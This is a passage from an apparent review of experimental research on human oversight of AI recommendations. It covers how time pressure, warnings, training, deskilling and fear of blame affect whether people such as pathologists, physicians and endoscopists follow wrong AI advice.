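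Some participants worked alone, some saw the recommendation and a short explanation before they answered, and some gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation. Those under time pressure had a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red when it ran out, but they could still answer. In the second of two experiments, 316 people were assigned to have timers throughout or not at all.

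| Group | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Saw advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Answered, then saw advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

Advice was "bad" if it recommended a wrong or inferior medicine. When advice came first, the timer raised the share of bad advice that people followed by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). It also cut the time they took per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, but their accuracy hardly changed. About 40% of the advice was bad, so the increase amounts to about 7 more bad recommendations followed per 100 puzzles, and choosing an inferior medicine still earned half marks.

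The timer lowered accuracy much more among people who worked alone than among those who had advice, so advice raised accuracy by 11 points without the timer and 23 points with it. But participants who saw the advice first improved on the AI's score of 0.70 by only 4 points with the timer, compared with 7 points without it. This result would satisfy an employer who wanted fast, fairly accurate decisions, but not one who was counting on people to catch the AI's mistakes.

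The averages also hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves according to how much bad advice they followed. Even under time pressure, both halves scored higher than people working alone, but only the more sceptical half scored higher than the AI. This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who follows less bad advice is likely to score higher. However, the pattern was much the same when the researchers sorted people by how much bad advice they followed in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the next ten.

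The first experiment had not found the effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and followed bad advice that came first 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under a timer kept their hurried habits after it disappeared, which blurred the comparison, and they designed the second experiment to avoid this. Their explanation is plausible, but only one of the two experiments found more commission errors under time pressure. If hurried habits also persist at work, a quiet afternoon may not be enough to restore careful checking, though the experiment tracked these habits only over minutes.

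### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology professionals to do a task from their own work: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when the percentage of tumour cells is too low. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

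The participants judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with an estimate from a real image-recognition model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. Half the judgements in each round had a ten-second countdown. Ten seconds was the average time per image of the fastest person in a pilot test (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

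Advice made the experts more accurate, whether or not they were hurried. When they worked alone, their estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the model's advice, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The hurried puzzle-solvers had also done better with advice than without it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of the 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the model. They found 38 cases among 560 estimates made with advice, or about 7%. The 560 include images on which the model was right and images on which the expert had been wrong from the start, so the share must be higher among the correct judgements that wrong advice could have overturned.

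Good advice corrected an initial mistake in 29 other cases. So among experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the model, slightly more became wrong than became right, even though advice reduced the average error. Some of the 38 might have changed their minds without advice, because pathologists' judgments vary a good deal on this task and no group repeated it unaided.

This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But 19 cases are too few to rule out an effect. Even if every estimate is treated as independent, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points, and a rise from 7% to 11% would matter in a hospital.

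Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these errors more severe. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 points in the 19 cases without the countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with it. They offer this as a description, not a statistical test. Errors varied so much within each group (standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points) that chance could well explain the gap.

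There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied on the model more in general. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far each expert moved from the unaided estimate towards the model's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). They also modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the model's. Under the countdown, the weight on the expert's estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the model's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts moved towards the model even when its estimate was worse than their own, although less than when it was better.

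More experienced staff relied on the model less. Each step up a four-point experience scale was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, about the same size as the increase from the countdown. This could reflect skill, or a stubbornness that makes people reject good advice.

The 2026 paper is a new analysis of the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication of the 2024 result. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also reanalyzes that experiment. It examined whether experts accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own mistaken estimate, a form of confirmation bias. The experts' final answers stayed closer to the model's when the model had been close to their unaided estimate. The coefficient for this link fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under the countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure weakened confirmation bias.

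But the coefficient would also fall if hurried experts simply gave all advice more weight. The apparent improvement may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured differently. Rosbach and colleagues suggest something similar, that hurried experts may follow the model whether or not it agrees with them.

### When hurry reduces reliance

Time pressure can also make people follow advice less. Cao and colleagues (2023), whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, studied people who gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They shortened the two phases separately. Giving people less time to study the problem before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance.

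Anchoring is a possible explanation. People often start from the first answer available, the anchor, and adjust away from it, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. People in a hurry therefore stay close to the AI's recommendation if they see it first, or to their own answer if they have just committed to one. In the drift-diffusion model, the order of events changes the starting point.

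This would explain the sharp rise among puzzle-solvers who saw the advice first. It also fits the pathologists, who had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier and could see the model's number when the countdown began. The explanation is harder to apply to those who solved a puzzle before seeing the advice, because their timer covered both phases, with 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for the revision. They followed only slightly more bad advice under pressure.

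Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with an AI's help, and their results support the anchoring account. According to Swaroop and colleagues, participants who had more time moved further from the AI's prediction and used their own knowledge more. Extra time would help in such cases only if people knew something the AI did not.

Anchoring does not explain every contrary result. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022) as evidence that people sometimes rely on a decision aid less when time is short. *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same experiments time pressure tended to lower accuracy, and that people using the aid did worse than the aid alone. Together, these findings suggest that hurried people rejected advice they should have taken, the opposite of what Rice and Keller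 found. Rosbach and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the task and its context.

Shajari and colleagues also describe work by Tatasciore and Loft, who found that high time pressure made people less accurate and increased their perceived workload. Making the aid more transparent improved accuracy and trust but did not remove the harm done by time pressure.

Most of these experiments on AI advice date from before 2025. Later work includes the 2026 analysis of the pathology data and Shajari and colleagues' experiment, which measured confidence instead of acceptance. Thirty computing students at McMaster University in Canada watched an AI play the arcade game Pac-Man. Every 50 steps or so, it prompted them for advice on which way to go. In one five-minute round they could take as long as they liked to answer, and in the other the AI disregarded any answer that took more than five seconds.

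Urgency did not change how much the students trusted the AI, but it appeared to lower their confidence in themselves. If the same happens to caseworkers, they might defer to the algorithm more even if they trust it no more than before, because people who doubt their own judgement need stronger evidence to override a recommendation. The experiment did not test whether lower self-confidence leads to more deference. It also reversed the usual roles by having the students advise the AI, and the students filled in the questionnaire only once, after both timed and untimed play.

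### From a countdown to a working day

A countdown does not reproduce the pressure of a caseload well. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting. Pathologists can spend longer on a difficult specimen by hurrying through easy ones, but a timer that restarts with every image limits that choice. The puzzle experiment came closer to a working day because participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, but they did not face a backlog that grew from one day to the next.

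Overriding a recommendation also took unusually little effort, because everything participants needed was on the screen and rejecting a recommendation took no more clicks than accepting it. These experiments therefore test how time pressure affects a person's judgement, but not whether a working day leaves enough time for overrides.

The participants had little to lose. The puzzle-solvers earned $7 for taking part, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group, and the best Pac-Man player won a book. The pathologists were volunteers whose estimates affected no patient, and they may have taken less care than usual. None of them had to explain an override to a manager or worry about a complaint. This could bias the results in either direction, since people with a job at stake might check more carefully or might follow the algorithm to protect themselves.

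Finally, much of the advice was bad. In the puzzles, 40% of recommendations were wrong or inferior, and the pathology model did poorly on about half the images. Few organisations would knowingly keep a system this unreliable. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a later experiment in the line of work Rice and Keller began, used a more realistic aid that was right 95% of the time.

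Researchers include so many errors because an experiment with few errors gives people few chances to miss one. But the high error rate makes it hard to estimate the harm in real workplaces. If time pressure also led people at work to follow 18 percentage points more of the bad advice, it would add fewer than two bad decisions per 100 cases in an office where 10% of the advice was bad, compared with about seven in the puzzles. This estimate assumes that people check just as carefully when errors are rare. They may well check less after seeing the system succeed so often, and a larger share of errors would then get through.

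## Experiments on training, lost skill and blame

People follow bad advice even when nobody is timing them, as the puzzle-solvers did, so extra time alone is unlikely to be enough. Organisations often turn to training as well, which can mean three different things. General AI literacy is knowing roughly how such systems work and that they make mistakes. Domain skill is the ability to do the task without the system. Practice with failures is experience of having to catch this particular system's mistakes. An employer can buy AI literacy as a short course, but domain skill takes years, and practice with failures requires someone to collect the system's mistakes and build exercises from them.

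### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) reported an early test using a simulated flight task. Participants trained about automation bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Working in pairs reduced neither. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to check, but when the system gives no alert, she has to remember to look for problems unprompted.

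An on-screen warning is the easiest form of AI literacy to provide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples "positive" or "negative" and got 10 wrong, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

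In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, that 20% were wrong, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group who never had the AI's help. The table gives the error rates for the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

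| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI went off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but their data don't establish this, because the difference between the two wordings was not significant. In the second experiment, the warning roughly halved the errors (p = 0.005 across both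 phases).

The third experiment repeated the second, but the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped afterwards, because only the unwarned group's errors then differed significantly from those of people who had never used the AI. That argument is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase either. The warning halved errors in one experiment and did almost nothing in a near-copy of it, so it is a poor safeguard.

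In the third experiment, people who had the AI's help followed about a third of its wrong recommendations, although most knew it was fallible and could have done the task without it. More than 80% said they had noticed it making mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People working alone made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Participants varied widely, with some following the AI on nearly all of these samples and others on hardly any.

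The warnings did not make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, the groups did equally well on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. A warning takes very little effort to add, so it may be worth having even if it does not reliably help.

### A course for physicians

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied people with far more preparation. All 44 physicians in their trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's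 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the remaining three was about twice the overall gap.

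The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without ChatGPT, and the control group had correct recommendations to draw on, so part of the gap between the groups may come from losing that help rather than from being misled.

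A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

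Physicians saw a benchmark figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light marking which answers to doubt. The trial tested both together and cannot separate their effects, but the tissue-sample experiments suggest that the traffic light mattered more, since participants in those experiments already knew the AI's general error rate. Physicians may also have shifted their deference from ChatGPT to the traffic light. If the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green when it should be red.

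In *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies and list AI literacy as one of several influences on automation bias, along with professional expertise and how hard a recommendation is to verify. They also warn that a complicated or misleading explanation may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A course that teaches people to read a system's explanations might therefore help some and mislead others.

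### Practice at catching failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, compared being told that an automated aid can fail with seeing it fail. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. All were told in training that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

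Participants who had experienced failures checked more, but still not everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it had tended to check less. The experiment was small, and its clearest result is about how much participants checked rather than how many errors they caught. It is still the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training, and it supports the EDPS's recommendation to include wrong recommendations in training.

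Working with a failing system is not enough for people to detect the malfunction, as Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was correct on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image of the sound also did not match the audio.

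The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

These participants saw many more failures than they would have in a normal training exercise, but they got no feedback on whether their answers were right. People learn very little from a wrong recommendation if nobody identifies it as wrong. The same problem arises in offices where the staff who accept or reject a score never learn how the case turned out. People who practise with failures probably need to be told soon afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

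### Forming a view first

*Cognitive forcing* techniques make people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation. One common version hides the recommendation until they have recorded their own answer. In the puzzle experiment, people under a timer followed bad advice less often when they had to answer first. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

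Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result with heart sounds. Half their participants saw the AI's recommendation first, and the other half classified each sound before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. The two groups did not differ in accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, the group that answered first was less accurate (52% compared with 65%). Because each group had only 24 people and the result was the opposite of the prediction, the study is better read as failing to find a benefit from answering first than as proving that it does harm.

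Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation often gave up a correct answer afterwards. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards were more accurate than their final ones. Yet their confidence in their initial answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. The trial shows that lower self-confidence and deference occurred together, but it does not prove that lower self-confidence causes deference, a link that Shajari and colleagues also left untested.

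Answering first may have helped with puzzles and not with heart sounds because the tasks differ in how easily people can check an answer. A puzzle-solver who disagrees with the AI can go back to the alien's rules and work out who is right. A physician who hears no murmur can replay the recording, but if it still sounds normal, she has only her own hearing to weigh against a system she believes is right 96% of the time. On this reading, an independent answer protects people mainly when they can check it. A caseworker with an income record in the file would be in a better position than one asked to predict whether a family will come to harm.

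The trial has limits. The AI declined much faster than it would in most real malfunctions, and every participant completed the four blocks in the same order. Participants also judged isolated recordings, with no information about the patient's other symptoms. In practice, those symptoms might expose some of the errors, while fatigue and competing tasks might hide others.

### Does expertise protect people?

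Domain skill gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
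|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, and their difference in skill appeared only when the suggestion was wrong. A manager who looked at results from a period when the system was working well could easily conclude that novices were as good as experts and staff the department accordingly.

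The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also relied less on the algorithm's recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results, though nearly half the participants had no professional experience. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

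These experiments did not randomly assign experience, so experts may differ from novices in other ways, such as seniority or a greater willingness to disagree. The findings therefore support keeping experienced people as reviewers more strongly than they support any particular training course. Among the things employers can teach quickly, practice with known failures has better support than general AI literacy, but the evidence is Bahner's small experiment and the inconsistent effects of warnings. An experiment would settle much of the question if it gave one group of caseworkers a literacy course, a second group practice with the system's errors, and a third group neither.

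### Colonoscopies without the AI

If domain skill protects against wrong recommendations, losing it would make reviewers less able to override them. Bainbridge predicted such a loss in 1983, and the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. If the tool fails to mark a growth, the doctor has to spot it unaided to avoid an omission error.

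Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The AI was then switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

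Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed growths they would previously have found.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The reasons for referral also differed, and were unknown for more than a third of patients. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the second period. The AI was assigned by date only after its introduction, so patients were not randomly assigned to the "before" and "after" groups. There was also no comparison group of doctors who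 worked through the same months without AI.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them AI-assisted. That is a 74% increase for the same doctors, even without the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, which the researchers excluded. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, in which case the fall would reflect caseload rather than lost skill. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre España, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

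It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for these figures to rule out harm, but any loss seems to have been mainly in finding less advanced growths.

### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

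*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

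| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group got significantly worse after it was turned off. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, and three found more.

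The result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with either a fall from 28% to about 23% or a small rise. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small polyps, a similar loss in Norway would not have shown up.

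Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they performed the procedures that the study counted, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore disappear once the AI has gone. This would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill. A doctor who works with AI on Monday may search less actively without it on Tuesday, even though she can still recognise an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on.

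Doctors who have lost a skill need retraining, while doctors who have stopped searching may need only a reminder or regular days without AI. The Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, though, and their detection rate fell on those days.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that detection without AI did not decline after the tool's introduction. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. An accompanying editorial took this as a sign of long-term learning rather than deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because the experience doctors gain over three years anyway could hide a loss of skill. The same objection applies to the inexperienced doctors in their own trial.

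The colonoscopy studies make deskilling plausible but do not establish it. One found a decline that a heavier workload might explain, and two found no decline. They measured detection with the AI off, but the situation that matters for oversight is when the AI is on and fails to mark a growth. None of them tested whether doctors who had used AI for months were less likely to notice such a growth.

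### Learning the system's mistakes

People can also learn a system's errors and repeat them when working without it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants misclassified 24% of the critical samples after the AI was removed, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. On new, ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had used the AI also chose its mistaken answer more often than people who had not.

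These participants had learned a wrong rule. They had not lost a skill through lack of practice, since they had learned the task minutes earlier and used it throughout. For a reviewer this could be worse than deskilling, because someone whose judgement has drifted towards the system's will not notice anything wrong. It would also weaken a common check on automated systems, in which staff decide some cases without seeing the score and managers compare the two sets of decisions. The two sets will agree if staff have absorbed the system's bias.

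The effect was shrinking by the end of the experiment, at least among unwarned participants, whose error rate fell from 35% with the AI on to 24% with it off. The task took about 13 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect fades within a day or builds over a year. Participants also lacked expertise that might have protected them, and the patients were not real.

### Blame from jurors

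A reviewer who can spot an error may still keep quiet if overriding is risky. Mock-jury studies test whether ordinary people assign blame as unevenly as the incentive model assumes.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that an AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

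| Missed condition | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed him considerably more when he had overridden a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave him little protection compared with having no AI, and those differences were small enough to be chance. The difference in blame between disagreeing and agreeing therefore came almost entirely from a penalty for disagreeing, rather than from the professional protection that the Canadian judges and lawyers seem to have expected.

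Suppose the incentive model's penalties for a wrong override and a wrong acceptance are in the same ratio as 72.9 to 50.0. With the earlier starting values, the penalty for a wrong override then rises from 2 to about 2.9, and the confidence a reviewer needs before overriding rises modestly, from 21% to 26%. Reprimands from a manager, which are more frequent than lawsuits, could easily matter more.

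The study also covers only one kind of mistake, a missed illness. A radiologist worried about being sued for missing an illness would be reluctant to overrule an AI that flagged a scan as abnormal, but would have no new reason to accept its judgment that a scan was normal. The likely result is more follow-up scans for healthy patients. This kind of blame would make people more cautious, so it would push them towards the algorithm only when the algorithm is more cautious than they are.

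An earlier experiment suggests that the content of the advice also matters. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI recommended a drug dose, a physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. A physician who knows this has good reason to follow an AI that recommends standard treatment, even for a patient who needs something else.

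Both experiments measured the opinions of people imagining a trial. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most disputes never reach a jury. More importantly, neither experiment included physicians deciding whether to override a recommendation, so the results establish a motive for deferring but don't show that physicians act on it.

### Accountability and loyalty at work

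Having to answer for their decisions can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who were not.

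This does not contradict the incentive model, because someone held accountable for accuracy is also blamed for a wrong acceptance and so has a reason to check. The experiment suggests that an employer can hold reviewers responsible without making them deferential, as long as it asks them to justify acceptances as well as overrides. However, the participants had no caseload, and on a busy day writing those extra justifications would take time away from checking.

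The largest experiment on oversight by working professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

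Discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman's loan application may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares many decisions. A reviewer who handles applications one at a time may therefore not notice the bias, even if she is willing to object. The professionals' own prejudices also affected their choices, so giving them more discretion would not necessarily have produced fairer results.

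Interviews after the experiment suggested that loyalty also played a part. Participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Such an employee may notice a questionable recommendation and accept it, even without any threat from a manager, because she believes her employer would want her to. More training in how the AI works would not change her decision, but a clear instruction from her employer might.

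That explanation rests on what volunteers said afterwards. The researchers did not randomly tell some participants that their employer valued fairness and others that it valued profit, so they could not measure how much loyalty changed the decisions. The evidence on blame has a similar gap. Neither the mock-jury studies nor the accountability experiment measured how often people overrode when the penalty for wrong overrides rose and the penalty for wrong acceptances stayed the same. It is reasonable to predict that such a change would suppress corrective overrides, but these experiments did not test that.

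## Field and natural experiments: workload, and whether overrides help

Field studies observe people with real workloads, whose decisions have real consequences. But researchers don't plant errors in the recommendations as they do in the laboratory, so it is harder to tell good overrides from bad ones. Some researchers have dealt with this by studying offices that assign cases to officials roughly at random, and one team used a software fault. These studies provide evidence on whether busy people defer more and whether decisions get worse when people override less.

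### When the queue grows

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025) studied workload in the laboratory, using a stream of customers instead of a countdown. Roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, made recommendations to customers in a simulated service job. Customers arrived quickly or slowly, and participants had advice from a good algorithm, a worse one, or no algorithm.

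Participants were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the good one made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly poorer ones. Rice and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated drones, where pressure increased reliance on the aid and whether that helped depended on the aid's quality.

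Haste may be only part of the explanation. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), the effect of customer load grew over time because participants who served more customers got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback on it. A caseworker who never finds out how her cases turn out would also feel the pressure, but she wouldn't learn when to trust the score.

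*Algorithm Reliance* also reports that only participants with both a good algorithm and a heavy load served customers faster than people without an algorithm, even though everyone would have gained by working faster. Deciding whether to take advice takes time. An office that raises caseloads because it assumes an algorithm speeds everyone up may take away the time staff need to override it.

Hospital drug alerts seem to show the opposite. Clinicians override prescribing software's warnings about problems such as dangerous drug combinations at high rates. Hospitals often blame alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts stop attending to them. Some of these overrides may be sound, however, because some alerts are irrelevant or arrive at the wrong moment.

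In both cases, people under pressure may be choosing whichever response takes less effort. The service workers could save effort by accepting the advice. A clinician can usually dismiss an alert with a click, while acting on it means reconsidering the prescription. Suppose a doctor can spare an average of 60 seconds per visit for alerts, and needs 5 seconds to dismiss one and 45 to act on one. With four alerts per visit, she can act on one of them and dismiss the rest. With eight, dismissing them all would leave her 20 seconds. Acting on an alert takes 40 seconds longer than dismissing it, so she can act on only one every two visits.

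In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used past primary care records to test possible reasons why clinicians override alerts. Clinicians were more likely to override alerts when a patient triggered several of them. But they found no relationship between overrides and clinicians' overall workload, which fits poorly with the idea that busy people choose the response that takes less effort.

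The two results are compatible if appointments last about as long on busy days as on quiet ones, because the time available for each patient's alerts would stay the same. But patients who trigger many alerts tend to be on many drugs, and their doctors may already know the risks and have good reasons to accept them. The overrides would then reflect better information and have little to do with time, which would weaken the theory. Records alone cannot separate these explanations. A trial could, by making acceptance the one-click response for half the clinicians and testing whether pressure then raised overrides in one group and lowered them in the other.

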